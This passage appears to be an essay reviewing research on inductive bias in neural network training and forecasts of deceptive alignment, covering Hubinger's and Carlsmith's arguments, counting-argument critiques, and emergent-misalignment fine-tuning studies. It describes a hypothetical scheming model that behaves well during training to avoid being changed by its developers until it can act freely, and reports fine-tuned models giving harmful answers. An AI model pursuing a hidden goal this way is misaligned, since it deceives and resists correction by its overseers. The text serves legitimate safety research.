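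Part of the difference between runs on any test comes from the particular questions in it. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimated how much of the difference would remain with unlimited questions. Across 1,000 runs on another language task, the error of the smaller BERT model had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 with unlimited questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Much of the variation in a small model's test score can therefore come from the choice of test questions, but a range of 66 points is far too wide to explain this way. If all the models had the same chance of answering each question correctly, and answered independently, even a test of 100 questions would give a standard deviation of at most five points.

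Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues later looked for this split in the models' parameters. One way to compare two trained networks is to measure the loss along a straight line between their parameters. The networks lie in the same basin of the loss landscape if the loss stays low, and a barrier separates them if it rises and falls again. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), grouping the 100 models by basin gave essentially the same two groups as grouping them by their diagnostic scores, one that used sentence structure and one that mostly ignored word order.

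A barrier explains why a model that has learned the shortcut might keep it, since small steps that lower the loss won't take it to the other basin. Why the model entered that basin still needs an explanation. The 100 models had the same architecture, pretrained weights and training examples, so a closed-form account could at best predict how many would end up in each group.

### When similar runs separate

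In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues studied when in training such splits occur. They trained identical copies of a network in the same way, except that they changed one copy's parameters at a chosen moment. Near the start of training from random weights, even changes far smaller than the usual random variation sent the copies towards different minima of the loss. The effect faded rapidly as training went on. Pretrained networks separated only when the change was much larger than the usual variation.

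The result for pretrained networks seems to conflict with the BERT experiment, where ordinary random choices were enough to produce two groups. One possible reason is that the BERT models also had new classifiers with different random weights. Another is that the training examples hardly penalised the shortcut, so small differences could determine whether a model learned it. Models in different minima can also behave the same way, and tests on ordinary data may not show whether they do.

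How much the seed matters also depends on the training set-up. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained 40 networks on each of several tasks and recorded statistics of their weights, such as average size and spread. They used these statistics to fit a model that divides training into a small number of states. On modular addition, the runs took several routes through these states, and some generalised thousands of epochs before others. On two image tasks, all 40 runs took the same route.

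Hu and colleagues traced this difference to the networks rather than the tasks. When they removed normalisation and residual connections from the image networks, the runs began to vary. When they made training on the grokking tasks more stable, for example by adding normalisation layers, the runs became more alike and the delay before generalisation became much shorter. This supports Hubinger's suggestion that developers could choose how path-dependent their training is. But these experiments compared the routes the runs took and how long they lasted, and different routes can still lead to the same function.

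### When a complex feature is worth its cost

In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, the learner chooses the solution with the lowest value of

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label because the solution's predictions are imperfect. The learner should switch from a simple feature to a complex one at

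N = (L of the complex feature − L of the simple one) / (D of the simple feature − D of the complex one)

Their main experiment used coloured pictures of handwritten digits, with the task of saying whether the digit was at least 5. The shape of the digit always gave the right answer, and the colour gave it 75% of the time. Predicting a label from a cue that is right 75% of the time leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. Suppose, as an invented example, that describing the colour rule takes 100 bits and describing the shapes of the digits takes 2,100:

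| Training examples | Total for colour | Total for shape | Preferred feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 911 bits | 2,100 bits | Colour |
| 2,465 | 2,100 bits | 2,100 bits | Either |
| 5,000 | 4,156 bits | 2,100 bits | Shape |

A more reliable shortcut takes more data to overcome. If the colour were right 90% of the time, it would leave only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the switch would come at about 4,260 examples.

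Too little data can favour a crude shortcut, but more data can also lead a network away from a robust feature and towards an elaborate shortcut. In another experiment, shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time, and colour was useless by itself because it indicated opposite labels in two equally large groups of pictures. A strip of pixels at the edge of each picture identified its group with one of 50 patterns specific to that group. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could combine them with the colour to predict every label. The networks relied mainly on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but with more data they switched to the patterns, which would not help with pictures from a new source.

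To estimate L, Marty and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large datasets in which only one feature was informative, and measured how well each network predicted the next examples. L is the total loss in excess of its final level. For example, if the loss on successive labels is 1, 0.6 and 0.3 bits before it settles at 0.1, L is 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.6 bits. The researchers then tested the formula by varying the reliability of the features and the number of edge patterns. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched features gradually and the formula predicts an abrupt switch.

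This result supports the compression account, but L measures how many examples a particular kind of network needs to learn a feature, so it can't be determined from a finished solution alone. A feature counts as simple if the network learns it quickly, and a step-by-step account would also predict that the network learns such features first. The formula adds a prediction of when a more accurate feature that takes longer to learn will take over, without following a network as it learns both. The experiments used only small networks and features that were easy to separate. Marty and colleagues expect real tasks to involve several partly useful features that interact.

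The formula is also less useful for explaining how models learn to form questions. Both rules fit the training questions without error, so D is zero for both, and no number of these questions would justify a more complex rule. The copied statements might, however. If representing sentences as trees helps a model predict thousands of statements, the better predictions may outweigh the complexity of the trees, and the main-verb rule then adds little more. This would fit the finding that statements determine which rule a model learns, but it would not explain why seeds disagree.

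### Simple patterns and common patterns

Several studies have found that networks learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones. According to Biderman and colleagues, Maria Refinetti and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained by SGD first used differences between the class averages, then the way pairs of features vary together, and only later relationships among three or more features.

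Suppose two pixels always match in pictures of one class and always differ in pictures of the other, and each pixel is bright half the time in both classes. The two classes then have the same average picture, so a network can separate them only by comparing the two pixels. If a third pixel is slightly brighter on average in one class, a network should start to use that pixel first, even though it is a much less reliable guide.

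Belrose and colleagues (2024) found the same order on real data. They tested partly trained networks on artificial examples that shared only the simpler statistics of the real ones. The loss on these examples fell and then rose, which suggests that the networks came to rely on more complex statistics that the artificial examples lacked. Biderman and colleagues also point to OpenFold, a network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It seems to learn the spatial dimensions one at a time, so its early predictions resemble flattened versions of its final ones.

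However, networks might learn these patterns early only because the patterns are common, as Biderman and colleagues suggested. To separate the two explanations, researchers need rules that differ in complexity but appear equally often in the training data.

In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained networks to generate black-and-white pictures of 36 pixels, divided into groups of equal size. Whatever the group size, every group in every training picture had an even number of white pixels, but larger groups made this rule more complex. With 4,096 training pictures, diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise, learned the rule after about 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. They did not learn it within a million steps for groups of nine or more.

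Frequency can explain only a little of this. A group of two pixels has two permitted patterns and a group of four has eight, so each pattern appears a quarter as often in the larger group, but learning took about 100 times as long. The number of pixels in the rule can't explain it either. A rule that a fixed number of the 36 pixels must be white involves all 36, yet the models learned it about as quickly as the parity rule for groups of two. Each pixel contributes separately to a count, but its effect on parity depends on all the others in its group. So complexity, in the sense of how many parts a network must combine at once, delays learning even when frequency hardly changes.

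### Variation near the limit of learning

The parity experiments also had a second possible solution, which was to reproduce the training pictures. Wang and colleagues found that the time at which diffusion models began to copy them hardly depended on the rule. It grew with the number of pictures, N, as roughly

35 × N^1.14 steps

This gives about 95,000 steps for 1,024 pictures and 460,000 for 4,096. With groups of six, the models memorised the smaller set before they could learn the rule. With 4,096 pictures, they could learn the rule first, but would later begin to copy.

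For groups of six, whether a diffusion model learned the rule depended on its random seed. With 4,096 pictures, two of three runs learned it and the third memorised instead. With 65,536 pictures, only one of three learned it. For groups of four, repeated runs learned the rule at nearly the same time. Models that generate the picture one pixel at a time also varied near the limit, learning the rule for groups of six after between about 2,000 and 20,000 steps. Three runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but the results resemble those for mixed statements, where most of the instability appeared when neither type dominated.

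Studies of random seeds can reach opposite conclusions about whether the seed matters, depending on how hard the task is. If every run learns the rule easily, or if none can learn it, the seed will seem unimportant. Near the boundary between these cases, the seed can matter because a small delay in learning the rule can let a competing solution form first.

### Changing the optimiser

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that the preference for simple solutions may not survive a change of optimiser, so it may not come only from the architecture and the data. Muon is a recent optimiser, popular because it trains networks quickly, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 language model. It treats each update to a layer's weights as a matrix, splits the matrix into directions, and makes the update equally large in all of them.

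In the linear networks discussed earlier, ordinary gradient descent learns strong directions first. A simplified version of Muon starts learning all the directions at once and at the same speed, and finishes each in a time proportional to the square root of its strength. With strengths of 3 and 1, it finishes the weak direction first, and the strong one takes about 1.7 times as long. Training doesn't slow down near saddles, so the network no longer learns in stages. The researchers show that this version of Muon also removes the stages in a simplified attention model, where gradient descent learns the attention heads one by one.

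One experiment used pictures of handwritten digits in which the position of one extra pixel also revealed the digit. After training, the researchers moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. Networks trained with SGD usually followed the handwriting, while those trained with Muon more often followed the pixel, although the architecture and data were the same.

SGD's preference for strong features helps only when the strong feature generalises. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the extra pixel brighter, it became the stronger feature, and SGD did worse than Muon on pictures without the pixel.

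In another task, small transformers continued sequences that moved around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. The training sequences moved forwards by one, two or three, or backwards by one or three. The transformer trained with SGD could also continue sequences that moved backwards by two, which were not in the training data, almost as well as those that moved forwards by two. The transformer trained with Muon learned all the training sequences but did badly on those that moved backwards by two. It spread the computation more evenly across its attention heads and seems to have learned the step sizes more separately.

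These are small networks on artificial tasks, and it is unclear whether Muon has the same effect on large language models. The compression formula could account for the optimiser, because Marty and colleagues define their cost L relative to a learning algorithm. Researchers could measure L again for each feature under Muon and check whether the formula predicts the change. But Dragutinović and colleagues also tried to restore the missing order directly. Networks trained with Muon generalised better when the researchers made the weights learn in a planned order, but not when they only presented the training data in a planned order.

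## Predicting misaligned goals in trained models

The networks that learned to form questions could follow either of two rules, because their training data fitted both. Some researchers expect the same problem with the goals of advanced AI systems. A system that behaves well throughout training may have the goals its developers intended. But it may instead have a different goal and behave well only because doing so serves that goal, for example by keeping the developers from changing the system before it can act freely. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, or scheming.

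*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) distinguishes deceptive alignment from ordinary dishonesty. For example, a dishonest language model may repeat a common programming mistake even though it could write the correct code. That mistake serves no further purpose, whereas a deceptively aligned model behaves well as part of a plan.

Honest and deceptive models can behave identically in training, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias. Hubinger therefore forecast the outcome twice, first assuming that training is highly path-dependent and then assuming that it isn't.

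### Three kinds of model that do well in training

Hubinger assumes that training is so varied and difficult that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of learning to collect the coin. Developers can correct this by moving the coin during training. If they correct enough mistakes of this type, three kinds of model remain:

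- An internally aligned model contains a full description of the intended goal and pursues it.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of doing what the developers want, and uses its knowledge of the world to find out what that is.
- A deceptively aligned model has an unrelated long-term goal, and does what the developers want until it can safely stop.

### From a crude goal to a deceptive one

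If training is path-dependent, the forecast depends on what the model learns first. In Hubinger's account, a model starts with proxies, which are crude goals that usually lead to good performance, such as moving right. Training improves the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world at the same time. Eventually the model learns that it is in training and what the training rewards. It then knows more about what the developers want than its proxies capture, so any change that connects this knowledge to its behaviour will improve its performance.

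Internal alignment requires a model's proxies to become perfect before the model learns about its training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely when the intended goal is complex. A crude proxy already gets most of the reward, so refining it brings smaller and smaller gains, while learning about the world continues to improve performance.

Corrigible alignment requires gradient descent to replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's knowledge of what the developers want. This avoids the timing problem, but the pointer has to be exactly right. A duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother has a simple pointer, which fails if a person raises it. Learning who its real mother is doesn't help, because its goal still refers to the first thing it saw. A model might similarly learn to do what one particular person says, and training would have to expose each error of this kind separately.

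To produce deceptive alignment, gradient descent only has to make the model's proxies long-term. Suppose a model starts out wanting coins in the current game and comes to want as many coins as possible over all time. If it understands its training, it can work out that it will get more coins later by doing whatever the training rewards now. It then uses everything it knows about what the developers want, without needing an accurate pointer to their wishes. Hubinger therefore expects this to be the shortest route to high performance.

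The long-term goal would then persist, because the model behaves equally well whether its goal is coins or stamps. Apart from regularisation such as weight decay, nothing in training pushes the goal to change. Rule B persisted in the earlier example for the same reason.

Path dependence would also give developers an opportunity to inspect a model's proxy goals early in training, before the model had any reason to hide them. Waiting until they catch a deceptive model would be riskier. Hubinger expects further training to make such a model more careful about when it misbehaves, because that is a smaller change than replacing its goal.

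### Comparing the finished models

If training isn't path-dependent, we can compare the finished models directly. Hubinger divides each into a world model, a search procedure that finds ways to achieve a goal, and the goal. All three kinds of model need about the same world model and search procedure, so the difference in complexity comes from the goal.

The table applies a program-length prior to goals of invented lengths:

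| Kind of model | What the goal has to specify | Length | Weight relative to the deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Everything the developers want | 1,000 bits | 2^(−980) |
| Corrigibly aligned | A reliable way to identify what they want | 60 bits | 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion |
| Deceptively aligned | Any long-term goal | 20 bits | 1 |

Making the intended goal more complex lengthens the internally aligned model's goal, and probably the corrigibly aligned model's too. The deceptive model's goal stays the same length, so a preference for simplicity should favor the deceptive model if the task is complex enough.

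A preference for fast computation, by contrast, favours honest models, because a deceptive model has to work out that it should behave well for now, while an honest one can start on the task immediately. Hubinger doubts that this will prevent deception, because developers keep building larger models that do more computation. On one translation task, networks just large enough to fit the training data had the worst test performance, which Hubinger takes as evidence that favouring speed harms generalisation. But that experiment varied the size of the network's internal representations. A narrower network has fewer parameters but doesn't necessarily take fewer steps in sequence, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of penalising long chains of reasoning.

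Hubinger concludes that training favours deception under both assumptions, but doesn't know by how much. If the gap is 10 bits, developers need to improve the odds of an honest model by a factor of about 1,000. If it is 10,000 bits, they may have to change training fundamentally. In the comments, Hubinger roughly estimated a 90% chance that reinforcement learning in complex environments would produce deceptive alignment if developers scaled it up indefinitely. His estimate was about 30% if language modelling turned out to be the first route to transformative AI.

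### The cost of an honest goal

Robert Kirk objected in a comment on the talk that a deceptive model also has to represent the training goal. It can't plan to do well in training unless its world model contains a description of what the training rewards and a way to refer to it. An honest model with the same world model could use the same reference as its goal, so the two models' goals would be about equally simple.

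Hubinger had answered a similar question by distinguishing a network's weights from its activations, the temporary values it computes for each input. A deceptive model doesn't have to store the developers' wishes in its weights, because it can work them out each time it runs. Deception might therefore need more computation but not a longer description. But an honest model could work out the developers' wishes in the same way, so the disagreement is about how many bits it takes to point to them correctly.

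Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimates that a model would save very few parameters by having a simpler, deceptive goal instead of an honest one. Suppose a model has 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15. Giving each concept its own label takes 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter, and the honest goal has a label of about average length, the simplest deceptive goal saves at most about 50 parameters. That is one part in twenty billion of a model with a trillion parameters.

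Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith considers two possibilities. A simpler goal may help only by freeing parameters for other work, so saving 50 of them would hardly matter. Or training may favour simple solutions even when they perform no better, as a Bayesian prior does. With a program-length prior, a 50-bit difference would give odds of 2^50 to 1 in favour of deception.

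The experiments on Boolean functions support an exponential preference for simplicity, but they measured the complexity of whole functions, not of goals. A fair comparison of the two models would have to include all their other differences. Carlsmith points out that a deceptive model's extra reasoning may need its own parameters, and only 50 of them would cancel out the parameters saved by a simpler goal.

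Carlsmith also estimates how much deception slows a model. If a network performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and a deceptive model needs at least ten of them to decide to behave well, it uses at least 0.1% of its sequential computation on that decision. Even if an honest goal required a million additional parameters, a deliberately high figure, they would make up only 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith therefore thinks deception's disadvantage in speed probably outweighs its advantage in simplicity. The calculation is rough, since a model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with other work or reuse an earlier conclusion. The differences in speed and simplicity may also both be too small to matter.

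Taken literally, the simplicity argument also has the odd implication that a model's long-term goal needn't have any connection to its training tasks, because training selects the simplest such goal regardless of the path it takes. A model trained to collect coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that were the simplest goal to specify. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and also notes that a model has a reason to scheme only if good behaviour protects its goal. If training will keep simplifying the goal anyway, the model may gain nothing by pretending to be aligned.

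### Whether training can reach a deceptive goal

Carlsmith's forecast depends on whether the path training takes affects which model results, and he guesses that it does. He thinks a comparison of finished models alone slightly favours honest models over scheming ones. He therefore considers scheming most likely to arise if a model happens to acquire a suitable long-term goal early in training and then keeps it.

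The evidence on path dependence is less clear than it may seem. Hubinger cites the BERT models that generalised differently as a sign that it is high, and Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with Bayesian sampling as a sign that it is low. Carlsmith points out that both results can hold at once, because random samples from a posterior also differ from one another. This forecast depends on whether training has to build a model's parts in a particular order. Evolution, for example, may never have produced wheels on animals because no series of small, useful changes leads to them.

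The same problem could prevent gradient descent from turning a proxy goal into a long-term one. Wanting coins forever may greatly improve performance, but gradient descent gets there only if wanting them for slightly longer already helps a little. Otherwise the gradient doesn't point toward the better solution, as in the parity problem, where a rule that used nine of the ten relevant inputs did no better than guessing. Carlsmith considers this a fairly strong objection to the idea that training would turn an honest model into a schemer, though high-dimensional networks might provide a gradual route.

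If gradient descent can make such changes, the number of possible long-term goals matters. In Carlsmith's analogy, if there are ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of Bob's house, the nearest is probably Chinese. Similarly, some goal that motivates scheming may be close to whatever goal a model has when it learns about its training.

But training will already have moved the model towards the intended goal. If developers reward gold coins and the model has learned to collect round gold things, changing "round gold things" to "gold coins" may be easier than making the goal long-term. An honest goal may have a larger advantage if the model has no separate goal, only habits and heuristics for the current task, because all of these would need redirecting.

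A long-term goal might also arise by accident, without gradient descent creating it as a route to higher reward. Developers can try to prevent this by penalising long-term goals before the model understands its training, when it has no reason to hide them. However, a model pretrained on text may already know a lot about how developers train models, which leaves little time for this. Weighing all these arguments, Carlsmith puts the probability at about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer, if the model pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human.

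### What counting goals can show

Much of Carlsmith's concern comes from a counting argument. Many long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, but only a few goals would lead it to do well in training honestly. So without further information, we should take scheming seriously.

Belrose and Pope (2024) argue against this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* by applying it to overfitting. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems and generalised to new ones. There are 100 million possible problems, and a function that fits the 992 examples can give any answer to the rest. Almost all such functions fail on new problems, so the counting argument wrongly implies that the network will fail too.

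Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to prefer one. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle. The probability that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random goal" is ambiguous in the same way until we know how training selects goals.

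A commenter on the essay replied that we should count parameter settings instead of functions. This is the volume account from the experiments on Boolean functions, and it correctly predicts that networks generalise. Counting can therefore still work as a method, but we can't work out from a list of possible goals how many parameter settings produce each one.

A commenter in the same discussion argues that the counting and simplicity arguments are the same. If a program reads its goal from a block of memory and the developers require a particular goal, every bit in the block has to be right. If any long-term goal is enough, the bits can take almost any values, so many more versions of the program work, as with the unused bits in Bushnaq's programs. The argument assumes that the model stores its goal in a separate place and that almost anything stored there would produce a capable schemer.

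Belrose and Pope reject that assumption. They think a model learns many habits that depend on context, and that a goal is just our summary of the resulting behaviour, so there is no separate goal for training to fill in at random. They also argue that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. This bias can't be absolute, since a language model's answer can depend on a single word such as "not". Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

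The overfitting argument fails, which shows that training doesn't sample evenly from all functions that fit, but not that it disfavours schemers. A schemer doesn't overfit in the usual sense, since it may understand new situations well and use that understanding for its own goal. To show that training disfavours schemers, we would need to know which property makes networks generalise and whether honest models have more of it than schemers.

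Some defenders of counting arguments reply that friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* answers with a comparison to biology. Only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse might produce one with legs, yet natural selection often produces legs. Carlsmith makes a similar point with invented numbers. If there were 2^100 deceptive goals for every honest one, and each step of gradient descent could rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to find an honest one. A large training run has far more steps than that, but they help only if something in training distinguishes the two kinds of goal.

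### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Researchers can study a related question in existing models. Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. If the dataset contains only harmful medical advice, at least two rules fit it. The model could learn to give harmful answers only to medical questions, or to give harmful answers in general.

Models fine-tuned on bad advice about one subject often learn something closer to a general rule and give misaligned answers on other subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three such models with 168 prompts on other subjects, taking eight answers per prompt. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, compared with 34.5% for financial advice and 27.3% for sports advice. Most answers were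 therefore still not misaligned by this test.

The experiments are evidence about how a model generalises when its training data fit both a narrow rule and a broad one, which is an earlier step in the forecast than deceptive alignment. They don't measure deceptive alignment itself, because the fine-tuning rewarded harmful answers and the models gave them openly.

Both accounts can explain why the broad rule has an advantage. A narrow rule may take longer to describe because it needs an extra condition that limits the harm to one subject. Pretraining may also have given the model internal features related to harmful behaviour in general, and strengthening them may be the quickest way to lower the loss.

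A small change to a model can produce broad misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a weight matrix. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, this means training 2,000 numbers instead of a million. They also produced it in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion in earlier work. Their models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, up from 67% in earlier work, so the misaligned answers weren't just a sign that fine-tuning had damaged the models.

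A small broad change doesn't prove that the narrow one would have to be larger. To compare them, researchers need a model that has learned the narrow rule. One way to encourage this is to penalize the model when its output probabilities move away from those of a safe reference model. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* evaluates this penalty and three other changes to fine-tuning, partly by whether they prevent broad misalignment while still allowing the narrow kind. If the narrow rule needs larger weights than the broad one to reach the same loss, or stops working after smaller random changes to the weights, it probably fills less of the parameter space.

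Changing how a model trains on the same data is a more direct test of path dependence. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one combination of model and subject. None improved the model's broad alignment without raising the training loss. In this case, at least, the tendency to generalise broadly didn't depend on a particular schedule. But all the runs used the same narrow data, so the result doesn't show whether teaching the model something else first would change the outcome.

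The content of the fine-tuning data also affects how far misalignment spreads. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (2026) found that misalignment appeared more readily when the test prompts had a similar underlying structure to the fine-tuning prompts, and when they left more room for a coherent harmful answer. A model may therefore learn a rule that covers many subjects but only certain kinds of request.

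Researchers disagree about whether mixing harmless examples into the fine-tuning data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) traced much of this disagreement to the length of the test prompts. In models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, lengthening the prompts changed the measured misalignment substantially.

Length also distorted an experiment on whether misalignment lasts. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. The researchers then found that this was largely because the good and bad examples had answers of different lengths. After correcting for length, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

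These cycles suggest that misalignment learned in fine-tuning doesn't become permanent. Hubinger's argument that a misaligned goal will persist applies only to a model that behaves well in training despite its goal, because gradient descent then has no error to correct. The fine-tuned models were behaving badly, so training them on examples of good behaviour did produce an error to correct.
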